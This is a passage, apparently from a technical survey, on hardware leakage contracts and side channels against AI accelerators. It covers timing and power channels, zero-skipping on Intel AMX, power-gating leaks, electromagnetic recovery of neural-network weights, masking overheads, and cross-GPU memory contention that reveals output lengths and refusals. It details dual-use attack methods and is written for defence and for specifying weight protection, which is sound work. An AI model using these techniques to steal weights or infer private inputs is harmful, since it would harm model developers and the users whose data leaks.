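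One version of Ibex has a slower multiplier whose running time depends on the size of an operand. LeaVe's contract for this version exposes the operands in full, while LeaSyn's exposes only the logarithm of one operand, roughly its number of digits.

The exception was a version of Ibex with a one-line cache, which scored 0.579. Its timing reveals whether an access goes to the same line as the previous one. LeaSyn's atoms can describe only one instruction at a time, so the contract had to expose the whole address of every load. The caches of a server processor will probably be much harder to describe precisely than this one.

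### Processors that execute out of order

All these designs execute instructions in order. Faster processors keep many unfinished instructions in a reorder buffer and execute each one when its inputs are ready. In *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024), Tan, Yang and colleagues extended automatic proofs to a very small processor of this type.

Checking a contract directly requires four machines: two simple ones that produce the contract traces, and two copies of the real processor that produce the attacker's observations. Tan and colleagues removed the simple machines by adding monitoring logic that reads the contract traces from the instructions the real processors retire. The model checker produced no proofs within seven days with four machines, but with two it proved that Sodor and secure versions of a small out-of-order core satisfy the contract.

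Their attacker sees the addresses on the memory bus as well as retirement times. They checked two contracts. One matches the constant-time policy, and the other, called sandboxing, requires that a program never load a secret into a register in a correct run.

Whether a defence works can depend on the choice of contract. One tested defence stops later instructions from using a loaded value until the load can no longer be cancelled. It satisfied the sandboxing contract, but the tool found an attack under the constant-time contract in less than a second. A constant-time program may already hold a secret in a register, where this defence does not protect it.

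They also examined BOOM, an open-source out-of-order core with about 136,000 lines of Verilog. In one attack, a program loads a secret from a misaligned address. The load raises an exception and never retires, but before the processor cancels it, the next instruction uses the secret as an address. An earlier tool had missed this attack because it checked only for mispredicted branches. After the researchers excluded misaligned addresses, the checker found further attacks through illegal memory accesses and mispredicted branches. When they excluded those too, it ran for 24 hours without producing a result.

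Proof time grew exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer. The small core's reorder buffer had four entries by default, while those in realistic processors usually have more than 100. Tan and colleagues think a small core already shows the essential kinds of leak, but their argument about the hardware does not prove this.

VeloCT can verify BOOM, but it proves a narrower property. According to *Scalable Verification With Applications to Hardware Security*, a dissertation that presents the tool, VeloCT finds a set of instructions that, in any combination, can process secrets without affecting timing. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only programs built entirely from these instructions. The set excludes branches and memory accesses, even when they use only public data, so the guarantee applies to almost no complete program.

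The table gives each tool's precision on the standard version of Ibex, measured on pairs of runs of the same program.

| Tool | Largest core with a complete proof | Precision on Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| LeaVe | Ibex, in order | 0.774 |
| LeaSyn | Ibex, in order | 1.000 |
| Contract Shadow Logic | Small out-of-order core with four buffer entries | Not measured |
| VeloCT | BOOM, out of order, for safe instructions only | 0.544 |

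*A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) also studied BOOM and identified some of the instructions whose timing depends on their operands: branches, integer division, floating-point division and square roots. It proved that basic arithmetic and multiplication take the same time for all operands. It did not examine memory accesses.

Larger processors may need proofs that people guide by hand. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) provides rules for such proofs and applies them to an abstract processor that sometimes executes two neighbouring instructions in the wrong order. The contract and the hardware would be out of step after one instruction, so the proof advances both by two instructions before comparing them. The abstract processor is much simpler than an RTL design.

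### What Arm, Intel and RISC-V promise

Commercial processors have closed designs, so outsiders cannot apply any of these tools to them. Instead, manufacturers publish lists of instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process. Arm calls its feature Data-Independent Timing (DIT), Intel calls its version Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT), and RISC-V has the Zkt extension, and Zvkt for vector instructions.

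Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) is meant for developers of cryptographic software, who need to know which instructions are safe to use on secret data. Some Arm and Intel processors can guarantee that the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process, but software has to switch on a special mode to get this guarantee. A RISC-V processor that supports Zkt always provides it.

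The need for a mode caused confusion because Intel's list appeared to describe instructions that always have data-independent timing. In *x86: enable Data Operand Independent Timing Mode*, a discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, a participant checked with the people who wrote Intel's list and confirmed that the mode affects the instructions on it. Even XOR, one of the simplest operations a processor performs, is therefore guaranteed data-independent timing only while the mode is on.

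These promises resemble leakage contracts. A rough translation into a contract would expose every operand of the unlisted instructions and none of the data operands of the listed ones. Reineke explains that this is not quite right, because the timing of a listed instruction may still depend on addresses, on constants in the program and on how the instruction is encoded. The manufacturers also do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, so a contract would have to model speculation explicitly. How to state the promises precisely as contracts is an open research question.

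Physical effects can further weaken leakage contracts. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* warns that software may be able to observe physical side channels as data-dependent timing.

### Testing closed chips

Researchers can still test a closed chip against a contract. The Revizor tool generates programs with pairs of inputs that give equal contract traces, runs them on the real processor, and looks for differences that an attacker could measure. Any such difference violates the contract. Dividing 0 by 0 and then 0 by 42 would be enough to show that Reineke's divider violates the contract that exposes only the dividend.

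Revizor can automatically find Spectre and other known attacks that exploit speculation. Researchers later made it more efficient by discarding programs that cause no visible speculation and by constructing inputs whose contract traces are certain to match. According to Reineke, this led to the discovery of several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Related work on exceptions found three more vulnerabilities. Scam-V, a similar tool for Arm processors, compares cache contents after each run. It found a weakness in the Cortex-A53.

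These tests see the processor only from outside, usually through an attack such as prime-and-probe, so they may miss leaks through other hardware.

Designers who have a processor's RTL can observe its internal state in simulation. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025) simulates two copies of a processor with different secrets and records where their internal states diverge. The tool then varies the programs that produced new or rare divergences, since these are more likely to lead to a visible leak. On the BOOM processor, programs that explored more of the processor's behaviour exposed contract violations sooner.

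*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) tracks whether data in registers can influence when instructions retire. It runs random sequences of supposedly safe instructions on Ibex, the in-order core Rocket and four sizes of BOOM, but leaves memory out of the model.

### No contract for GPUs or matrix units

All of these contracts describe CPU cores. There appears to be no published leakage contract for a GPU or for a matrix unit, the hardware that does most of the arithmetic in a language model. The results for BOOM suggest that multiplication and addition can have constant timing, but a proof about one CPU core does not apply to a different chip.

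The Instruction-Level Abstraction project has done part of the groundwork by developing ways to describe accelerators through instructions, as manuals do for CPUs, and to check that the RTL matches the description. These descriptions cover each instruction's results but not its timing, so someone would have to add what each instruction exposes.

A leakage contract for NVIDIA's GPUs has to apply to the machine code below PTX, for which outsiders have no documentation. Many threads on a GPU also share caches and memory, so how long an instruction takes can depend on what other threads are doing. Contracts like LeaSyn's, whose atoms each describe a single instruction, could cover this dependence only by listing far more information as leaked than actually leaks.

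## How weight values affect an accelerator's timing and power

The constant-time policy protects the weights in a dense matrix multiplication only if multiplications and additions take the same time for all numbers. Measurements on Intel's matrix unit show that the time sometimes depends on the numbers. Even when it doesn't, the hardware draws different amounts of power for different numbers, which an attacker can measure with a probe or sometimes infer from changes in clock speed.

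### From flipped bits to running time

A chip uses energy each time a bit on a wire or in a register flips. If a four-bit register holding 0 receives 15 (1111 in binary), all four bits flip, but if it receives 8 (1000), only one does. Engineers call the number of flipped bits the Hamming distance. A matrix multiplication writes a series of partial sums into registers, and those sums depend on the weights, so the weights affect how much energy the multiplication uses.

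The effect is large on data-centre GPUs. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100, using matrices of the same size but with different contents. Power varied by up to 67%, depending on the values in the matrices, their positions and how many were distinct. On the newer H100 and H200, which draw at most 700 watts, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found a difference of up to 100 watts between constant and random data.

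Whether a difference in power becomes a difference in time depends on the GPU's power cap. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, give the cap as about 1,000 watts for NVIDIA's B200 and 400 for the H100 NVL. If a job would exceed the cap, the GPU lowers its clock speed and voltage until power equals the cap, and the running time is then roughly the job's energy E divided by the cap P. Below the cap, the clock can run at its maximum speed f, and the running time is the number of cycles C divided by f. Together, these give

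t ≈ max(C / f, E / P).

Suppose a job takes 1 millisecond at full clock speed on a GPU with a 1,000-watt power cap. If one set of weights needs 0.8 joules and another needs 0.9, both jobs take 1 millisecond, because the GPU draws only 800 or 900 watts. If the two sets need 1.1 and 1.2 joules, the GPU has to slow down to stay under the cap, and the jobs take about 1.1 and 1.2 milliseconds. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because the GPU lowers its voltage along with its clock speed, which reduces the energy each job needs.

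Liu and colleagues demonstrated the link between energy and time with a matrix-multiplication program that used 5.6% less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library and ran 5.19% faster, even though it needed 0.6% more cycles. They changed the program, not the numbers in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier results on the effect of the numbers, both of which fit the formula. In one, an A100 ran about 4% slower on random values. In the other, power changed by nearly 40% but running time did not, because the GPU was not slowing its clock.

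The Hertzbleed attack uses this effect on ordinary x86 processors. The processor adjusts its clock speed to its power draw, so an attacker can learn about data with only a timer, which would once have required a power probe. Later research extended the attack to on-board graphics processors. The attack is slow, however. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) puts its highest rate at 10.5 bits per hour, against cryptographic software that developers have since replaced.

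Hertzbleed matters for proofs because it works on code whose cycle count does not depend on the secret. The processor proof by Lau and colleagues, like the other proofs about leakage contracts, measures time in clock cycles. Two runs can match in every cycle and still take different amounts of time if the cycles are longer in one of them. To cover this, the observation function would have to return real time, and the hardware model would have to include power draw and the rules that set the clock speed.

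Domains may also share a clock speed, and the time-protection theorem requires the kernel to reset or partition everything that affects timing. A Trojan can raise or lower the chip's power draw by choosing which numbers to multiply. This may change the clock speed, and with it the speed of a program that runs beside the Trojan or after it.

An operator can remove this channel by fixing the clock at a speed that keeps power under the cap even for the most demanding values. The 4% figure suggests the slowdown may be small, although one measurement on an A100 is not enough to choose a safe speed for another chip. On a weight server, the channel is probably strongest while the model processes a prompt. Liu and colleagues note that power-intensive matrix programs dominate this stage. When the model generates its answer one token at a time, the chip spends more of its time fetching weights from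 memory and is less likely to reach the cap.

### Zero weights on Intel's matrix unit

Operand values can affect timing even when the clock speed is fixed. Recent Intel server processors include Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in each CPU core that multiplies small matrices. Dizani and colleagues timed programs of 1,000 AMX multiplications on a Xeon Gold 5420+. The programs averaged 54,005 cycles when the operands contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero, and 38,747 when all were zero. The difference persisted when the researchers switched off Turbo Boost, Intel's automatic frequency scaling, and fixed the CPU's clock speed.

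Dizani and colleagues used this difference to attack a network with a single layer. The attacker was an unprivileged process that sent inputs to the network and timed the replies. It needed no access to the network's memory or outputs, and could run on a different core. The attack works because a nonzero input adds time only if the weight it is multiplied by is also nonzero. After 50 minutes of measurements, they could tell which of 64 hidden weights were zero, with no errors. After five minutes their success rate was 60%, which is little better than guessing if about half the weights are zero.

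The attack recovers 76.8 bits per hour, one bit per weight, indicating whether that weight is zero. At the same rate, finding the zeros in a model with 70 billion weights would take about 100,000 years. The attack also doesn't reveal the size or sign of the other weights. Most language models have few weights that are exactly zero, unless their developers have removed small weights or rounded the weights to a coarse format.

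The cause is not entirely clear. Dizani and colleagues suggest that AMX has something like the zero-skip multiplier in *Granite*. But they could measure a significant timing difference only after the unit had been idle (a "cold" state), whereas a simple zero-skipping circuit should save time in any state. They also found signs that AMX has its own clock, which speeds up in several steps after a pause, and that the operands affect how long this takes.

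Keeping the unit warm at all times would therefore hide the zeros. Dizani and colleagues measured a 2.59 to 12.33% increase in power use, with no loss of speed, since the unit stays in its fastest state. A proof would also require showing that no difference remains in the warm state. Otherwise, a leakage contract for AMX has to list the number of zeros, or something close to it, as exposed by each multiplication.

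### A matrix unit that powers down

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, traced the cold states to power gating, which switches off unused parts of a chip. It found that AMX has five levels of readiness, depending on how long ago a program last used it. Waking it can delay a single instruction by up to 20,000 cycles. A program that shares the core can time its own AMX instruction to learn whether another program has used the unit recently.

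This reveals when a model multiplies matrices, but not which numbers it multiplies. For an ordinary dense model, the pattern is the same for all weights of a given shape. The pattern becomes informative when the amount of work depends on values the model computes, as with early exit and mixture-of-experts routing. These designs also break the constant-time policy.

Kalyanapu and colleagues used the channel to tell whether an example was in a model's training set. Models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on, so a model with early exit tends to stop sooner on them. On a Transformer with early exit, the attack was 81% accurate, correctly classifying 78% of the training examples and 84% of the others. They also detected which expert a mixture-of-experts model had used, with 100% accuracy. That attack requires the experts to need different amounts of work, for instance because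 they differ in size.

Neither attack recovers weights, but power gating can also transmit data. When Kalyanapu and colleagues used it as the final stage of a Spectre attack over a busy network, it leaked 0.067 bits per second from the victim's memory. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key that decrypts the stored weights would take a little over an hour.

In a later article also titled *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) stress that the channel comes from a power optimisation, not from a bug. Lenovo has released firmware that closes the most serious variants on its servers. The most practical remedy, according to the 2025 paper, is to switch AMX off whenever the processor switches programs, which raises power use by 2 to 12%. This applies the idea behind the reset in seL4's domain switch to the matrix unit. It prevents one program from learning what the previous one did, but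 a client who times the model's replies can still detect an early exit.

### Conflicting evidence on the A100

*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPUs also skip zeros. If so, the fixed clock that stops Hertzbleed is not enough to protect them. In the attack, a remote client sends ordinary requests and times the replies. The server looks up a private fact about a person, such as a medical procedure, and feeds it to the model along with the request. Different facts produce different numbers of zeros inside the network, and so different response times.

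This attack picked the correct surgical procedure out of ten 70.3% of the time on an A100 with its frequency locked, and about 61% of the time on Intel hardware. Asher and colleagues attribute the leak to zero-skipping in the GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, and report an average timing difference of 10,000 cycles for the instruction that drives them. NVIDIA and Intel confirmed the findings, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

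The GPU delays were measured, but it is less certain that zero-skipping caused them. The direct evidence for zero-skipping is that an AMX operation at a fixed clock speed uses 12 nanojoules on zeros and 15 on nonzero values. But zeros also flip fewer bits, so they would save energy even if the hardware skipped nothing. That test was also on Intel's unit, not the GPU. Tao and colleagues cite an A100 result in which power changed by nearly 40% but running time did not change, which is hard to reconcile with a tensor core that skips zeros. Some other part of the GPU or its software may have caused the delays.

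The networks in these tests were also small, with at most about a million weights, and used an activation function that turns all negative values into zeros. Many current language models use smoother functions that rarely produce an exact zero. Asher and colleagues recovered facts about inputs, not weights. Still, a specification cannot assume that a GPU multiplies all numbers in the same time unless NVIDIA promises this, as Intel and Arm do for certain CPU instructions, or someone tests each model of GPU.

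Asher and colleagues estimate that disabling zero-skipping on AMX would add 25% to the energy per operation and double the running time. They prefer to hold each reply until the worst-case time has passed, which had an average overhead of 7.24% in their tests.

### Weights from electromagnetic and power measurements

A timer gives one number for a whole matrix multiplication, and thousands or millions of weights contribute to that number. Someone with physical access can get much more detail by placing a probe near the chip. The chip's changing current produces an electromagnetic field, which the probe can record billions of times per second, often enough to separate operations that involve different weights.

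Analysts usually interpret such recordings with correlation analysis. If the inputs are known, each possible value of a weight would produce a different series of partial sums, and so a different series of bit flips. The analyst compares these predicted bit flips with recordings of many runs, called traces, and picks the value that fits best. Noise from the rest of the chip averages out with more traces, and an attacker can keep collecting them because a model's weights stay the same for months.

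Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU this way, in *BarraCUDA*. They targeted the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA boards for devices such as cameras and drones. The model was a variant of EfficientNet, an image classifier. They assumed that the attacker knows the model's architecture, owns an identical board to practise on, and can open the device and place a probe.

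Collecting traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano, and aligning them took another one or two. On the Orin Nano, each step took a day. A computer then needed five or six minutes to work out each weight, and this work can easily be split among many computers. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access.

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but language models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the method to tensor cores. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and many threads in a warp use the same weight at the same moment. *Kraken* predicts the combined effect of these threads, whereas *BarraCUDA* predicted the effect of one. *Kraken* can also combine several moments when the chip uses the same weight.

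With a probe on an Orin Nano and specially chosen inputs, the researchers recovered all 288 eight-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The attack typically needed a few hundred thousand traces or fewer, and in one case about 10,000, whereas *BarraCUDA* had needed millions.

*Kraken* also includes a test with an antenna placed behind glass, up to one metre from the target. The target was an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The signal showed how many tokens the model had generated, and statistical tests showed that the signal also depended on the weights.

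To test whether they could identify a weight, the researchers took one group of eight weights from each of three matrices, assumed the attacker already knew seven weights in each group, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They used two million traces. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

Without that head start, the attacker would have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight, or about 18 trillion. The attacker would also have to keep part of the calculation constant while varying the rest, which is hard with a language model because text can only select from a fixed table of input vectors. The researchers say the long-distance attack is not yet practical.

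In October 2026, *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) reported the exact recovery of a high-precision weight from the power draw of much simpler hardware, an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. The researchers first recorded 50,000 power traces with known weights to build a statistical profile of the chip. They then used the profile to find one unknown 32-bit weight in a network of 67 weights. With 171 traces, they recovered every bit of the weight in 99% of trials, and with 263 they did so in every trial.

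Several conditions made the attack easier. The unknown weight was used in the first multiplication of the run, the attacker chose the number it was multiplied by, and the processor did the arithmetic in software, one small step at a time. Fillo and colleagues also built the profile and ran the attack on the same physical board. A data-centre GPU, by contrast, performs thousands of multiplications at once, at a clock speed more than a hundred times higher.

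Power measurements can also reveal coarser facts about the weights, even without a probe on the chip. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision of a model's weights lowered the average power of H100 and H200 GPUs by up to 20%. Someone who can read a server's power meter may therefore be able to tell which number format the weights use.

### How much of a large model these methods reach

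The table lists the largest results that concern the weights themselves.

| Work | Chip | Model | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizani and colleagues | Xeon with AMX | One layer | Which of 64 weights were zero |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, Jetson Orin Nano | Image classifier | Full weights, at 5 to 6 minutes of computing each |
| *Kraken*, probe at the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | Two layers | All 288 weights of the first layer |
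| *Kraken*, antenna | RTX 4090 | Language model with about a billion weights | Short lists of values for three weights, given seven others for each |
| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | 67 weights | One 32-bit weight, exactly |

None of these comes close to a large language model. At *BarraCUDA*'s speed, recovering 70 billion weights would take more than 600,000 years on one computer, or more than 60 years on 10,000 computers. These estimates assume the traces are as clean as those from a small board. Errors are also a problem, because an attacker needs each layer's output to analyse the next, so mistakes in early layers spoil the predictions for later ones.

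Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University reviewed the field in April 2026 on Computer Architecture Today, the ACM SIGARCH blog. He concludes that side channels have often revealed a model's architecture, but that none can recover a language model's weights in a way that scales. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) goes further, describing timing attacks as "limited to coarse properties like model size or architecture".

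Jain and colleagues are referring to attacks that measure congestion on shared links, where delays depend on traffic, not on the values sent. Their statement does not hold for all timing attacks, because Dizani and colleagues used timing to learn a fact about each of 64 individual weights. Rakin's claim is about scale, and the results in the table support it.

Even small leaks may be harmful. Rakin points out that a thief needs only a model that gives the same answers, not the exact weights. Partial information, such as the signs of the weights or the positions of the zeros, could make it easier to train a copy. The size of this effect is unknown for large models, and Rakin calls for research on it.

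*Kraken* also suggests that a thief could target only the weights a company adds when it adapts a public model. Many companies do this with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the public ones unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA typically adds about 65,000 weights to the 16.8 million public ones. That is still more than 200 times the number that *Kraken* recovered, and it covers only one matrix. This shortcut doesn't apply to a weight server that holds a developer's own model, because none of that model's weights are public.

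An attacker with physical access may have easier options than electromagnetic attacks. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack called Hermes, which taps the link between the host processor and the GPU and reconstructs a network without errors. In about eight hours, they also rebuilt 11 GB of a Llama model from a copy of GPU memory. Encrypting the link stops the first attack, but current GPUs keep the weights unencrypted in their own memory. Electromagnetic attacks become important once an operator has blocked these simpler ones.

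Noise and the computation required currently limit weight recovery through these channels, but no proof rules it out, and these limits have already weakened. *Kraken* used at most a tenth as many traces as *BarraCUDA*, on a chip with a higher clock speed. A specification could reasonably treat full recovery through these channels as impractical today, but it should record this as an assumption that needs regular review.

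### Masking and power contracts

Masking is the main way to make power draw independent of a secret. It splits the secret into random pieces, called shares, and computes on each share separately. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 16, the weight w is 3 and the input x is 5. The program picks a random number, say 11, and stores the weight as the shares 11 and 8, since 11 + 8 = 19, which is 3 modulo 16. It then computes

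- 11 × 5 = 55, which is 7 modulo 16
- 8 × 5 = 40, which is 8 modulo 16.

The two results add up to 15, which is 3 × 5. Each share by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, so the power drawn while the chip handles one share is independent of w. Masking also hides zeros, because a share of a zero weight is no more likely to be zero than a share of any other weight.

Masking works only if the hardware never mixes the shares. One variant splits a weight w into shares a and b so that w = a XOR b, where XOR gives a 1 wherever the bits of a and b differ. If the chip overwrites a with b in the same register, the bits that flip are exactly those that are 1 in w. No bits flip when w is 0, and four always flip when w is 15. This mixing isn't visible at the instruction-set level, because each instruction handles only one share.

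A power contract adds the missing information. Like a leakage contract, it describes each instruction, but it lists the combinations of values that may affect the power draw at each moment. For the register above, it would list a and b together. Write L(s, r) for the values listed at some moment in a run with secret s and random masks r. A masked program is safe under the contract if, at every moment and for all secrets s and t,

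L(s, r) and L(t, r) have the same probability distribution

when r is random. A timing contract requires two equal traces, but here the traces vary with the masks and only their distributions have to match. In the example, the pair (a, b) has a different distribution for each w, so the program fails the check. A programmer could repair it by clearing the register between the two writes, if the contract confirms that this separates them.

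The condition covers one moment at a time, so an attacker who combines measurements from two moments can defeat masking with two shares. The usual response is to use more shares. Showing that a chip satisfies a power contract also requires analysing its individual logic gates, because wires can flip several times within a clock cycle before they settle. GPU manufacturers do not publish their designs at that level.

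Masking a large model would also add a great deal of overhead. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) list masking among the standard defences, say it increases latency and moderately increases power use, and cite a masked accelerator for small networks that use fixed-point numbers. Floating-point weights do not split into uniformly random shares, so a masked model needs integer arithmetic with a fixed modulus.

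Take eight-bit weights whose products the chip adds up in 32-bit registers. The shares have to be 32 bits wide, or their sum would no longer give the right total. The tensor cores multiply eight-bit numbers, so the program has to break each share into four pieces. After the first layer, the inputs depend on the weights and need masking too. The product of two masked numbers is

(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂,

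which means four multiplications of 32-bit numbers. The program must also add fresh random numbers before it combines these terms, because w₁x₁ + w₂x₁ equals wx₁, which no longer hides w completely. In a straightforward implementation, the costs per weight are:

| | No masking | Masked weights, public inputs | Masked weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of storage | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Eight-bit multiplications | 1 | 8 | 40 |

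A model with 70 billion weights would grow from 70 GB to 560 GB. Generating one of the two shares on the chip from a short random seed would halve that. The server would also have to keep choosing new masks, because an attacker could recover each reused share by correlation analysis and add the two together. Rewriting the weights for every pass through the model would add a lot of memory traffic to a task that memory speed often limits already. The activation functions between layers also need extra steps because they cannot work on each share separately.

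Masking is more realistic for the code that decrypts the weights when the server starts, since a key has only a few hundred bits. For the model itself, *Kraken* recommends metal shielding against distant antennas, and names masking or running operations in a shuffled order as defences against a probe at the chip. Shielding adds no computation, but it protects the weights only while nobody can open the enclosure.

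## Contention for memory and interconnects between tenants

A co-tenant can measure how much another customer's work slows its own, even though it cannot attach a probe to the chip. Two programs contend for hardware when both need it at once and one has to wait. This often happens at the memory controller, which schedules requests to main memory.

Flushing a cache erases the traces a program leaves there, but it does not stop leaks through contention. *DAGguise* (Deutsch, Yang et al., 2022) explains that an attacker can prepare a cache before the victim runs, but at a memory controller the attacker has to send requests while the victim is sending its own. The victim's request delays the attacker's only until it finishes, so there is nothing left to erase. Tenants on different cores or GPUs also run at the same time, so there is no switch between them when a kernel could reset shared state.

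### Where two tenants meet

When a GPU writes an intermediate result to the host's memory, the request passes through several stages, and other tenants may be using each of them.

| Stage | What happens there | Who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores and caches | A core issues the request, which passes through the GPU's caches | Tenants on the same GPU |
| PCIe link | The request travels from the GPU to the host | Tenants on the same GPU, or on GPUs behind the same switch |
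| IOMMU | The IOMMU checks the address and translates it into a physical one | Tenants whose devices use the same IOMMU |
| Host memory controller | The controller queues the request and sends it to the memory chips | All tenants whose data is in that memory |

The IOMMU keeps recent address translations in a small cache. When a translation is missing, the IOMMU looks it up in tables in the host's memory. This lookup, called a page-table walk, sends extra requests to the memory controller.

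Memory chips contain banks that can work in parallel, and each bank has a buffer that holds the row of data it used last. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which an attacker's read normally takes n cycles. If the victim uses a different bank at the same time, the read takes slightly longer (n + Δ) because the two requests share a queue and a bus. If the victim uses the same bank and row, the read takes 2n cycles because the attacker has to wait for the victim's whole request. If the victim uses a different row in the same bank, there is a further delay ε because the bank has to close one row and open another. The attacker can therefore learn when the victim uses memory, and roughly where.

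### Two GPUs and one memory controller

A timing channel can exist between customers even when each has a separate GPU. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, tested a workstation whose two GPUs had separate PCIe ports, separate IOMMUs and no direct link, but used the same host memory controller. An attacker's program, running without special privileges on one GPU, timed reads of its own buffer in host memory. These reads slowed down when the other GPU wrote to host memory. The channel also worked between containers and between user accounts.

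The delay to the attacker's reads depended more on how many different memory pages the victim wrote to than on how much data it wrote. When the victim wrote at a steady 4 GB per second, reusing a small region barely slowed the attacker's reads, but spreading the writes over a large region delayed each read by about 80 nanoseconds. The delay grew with the size of the region and levelled off at around 24 MiB. Higher bandwidth increased the delay only if the region was large enough. Each extra GB per second added about 1 nanosecond for an 8 MiB region and 3.8 nanoseconds for a 128 MiB region.

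Song and colleagues think page-table walks are the cause. A victim that uses many pages needs more translations than the IOMMU's cache can hold, so the IOMMU keeps reading the page tables, and those reads compete with the attacker's.

They ran several controls to locate the cause:

- **Switching off the IOMMU.** The delay fell from 70 nanoseconds or more to about zero, and came back when they switched the IOMMU on again.
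- **Changing the memory controller.** On a server with two processors, each with its own memory, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845. A victim on the other controller added 0.3.
- **Replacing the victim's GPU with a CPU program.** This caused the same kind of delay, but only when the program's data no longer fitted in the CPU's cache and its requests began to reach main memory. The contention is therefore outside the GPUs.

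The evidence is strong for the memory controller but weaker for page-table walks, because switching off the IOMMU may also change other parts of the path. Song and colleagues could not repeat that control on their other two machines, and a test with larger pages, which should have required fewer translations, was inconclusive.

GPU writes to the host caused the delays. GPU reads from the host, which carry the weights to the GPU, changed the attacker's timings by at most 3 nanoseconds. One victim model received about 8 GB of weights per second and sent back about 1 GB of other data, and Song and colleagues attribute the leak to the data it sent back.

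### What the attacker learned

In the covert-channel test, a Trojan on one GPU sent 512 random bits to a program on the other at 20 bits per second without errors. In repeat tests, 1 to 2% of the bits were wrong at that speed, and about 9% were wrong at 100 bits per second. At 20 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds, but sending a large model's weights would take thousands of years.

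The other two attacks needed no Trojan. The victim was a language model that kept some of its weights in host memory, which operators do when a model is too big for the GPU. This produces steady traffic while the model generates text, so an attacker can estimate the length of the output from how long the traffic lasts. The attacker sent no prompts and saw no answers, but ranked the requests by output length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation was at least 0.95.

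These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers set the output lengths themselves and counted only runs in which the attacker could tell where each request began and ended, which was six runs out of nine for the three larger models. When a model could stop on its own, within a 256-token limit, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The attack failed when requests were a second or less apart, or when the server handled two at once. It also required the host's memory to be busy, although the attacker could create that load.

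An attacker can use the same measurement to tell whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker's accuracy was 95.5%, averaged over refusals and answers. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and the attack failed in a third. The attack was unreliable on a Llama model and did not work on a Mistral model, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

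None of these attacks recovered weights or identified the model's architecture. But the output length depends partly on the weights, so leaking it to a co-tenant still violates strict noninterference.

### The production system that did not leak

Song and colleagues also attacked vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, together with LMCache, which moves a model's stored intermediate results to host memory. They tried four configurations, one of which wrote to host memory at up to 8.47 GB per second. In all four, the attacker did no better than chance at telling whether the model was working.

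The probable reason is that this system writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the attacker could detect a continuous stream of 50 GB per second but barely detect the same rate in short bursts. The bursts also carried less data overall, so the test does not show whether the gaps or the lower average rate made them harder to detect. The leaking models also ran on a different machine from vLLM, so the hardware may have contributed.

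Song and colleagues suggest that the channel needs an average data rate of more than about 2 GB per second. Operators should not treat lower rates as safe, because this figure comes from a single series of measurements on one machine, and elsewhere in the same study the attacker could detect the activity of a model that wrote less than 1 GB per second.

They tested two defences. Placing tenants on different memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal. The other defence, footprint flattening, makes the victim always write to the same large number of pages. Without flattening, an attacker could tell a small region from a large one 96% of the time. When the victim always used 256 MiB, this fell to 47%, no better than guessing, even though the attacker had retrained against the defence.

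Flattening uses memory bandwidth, and nobody has measured its overhead on a real server. It also hides only the size of the region. To hide output length, the server would have to keep up the same traffic between requests.

### Links, partitions and shared cores

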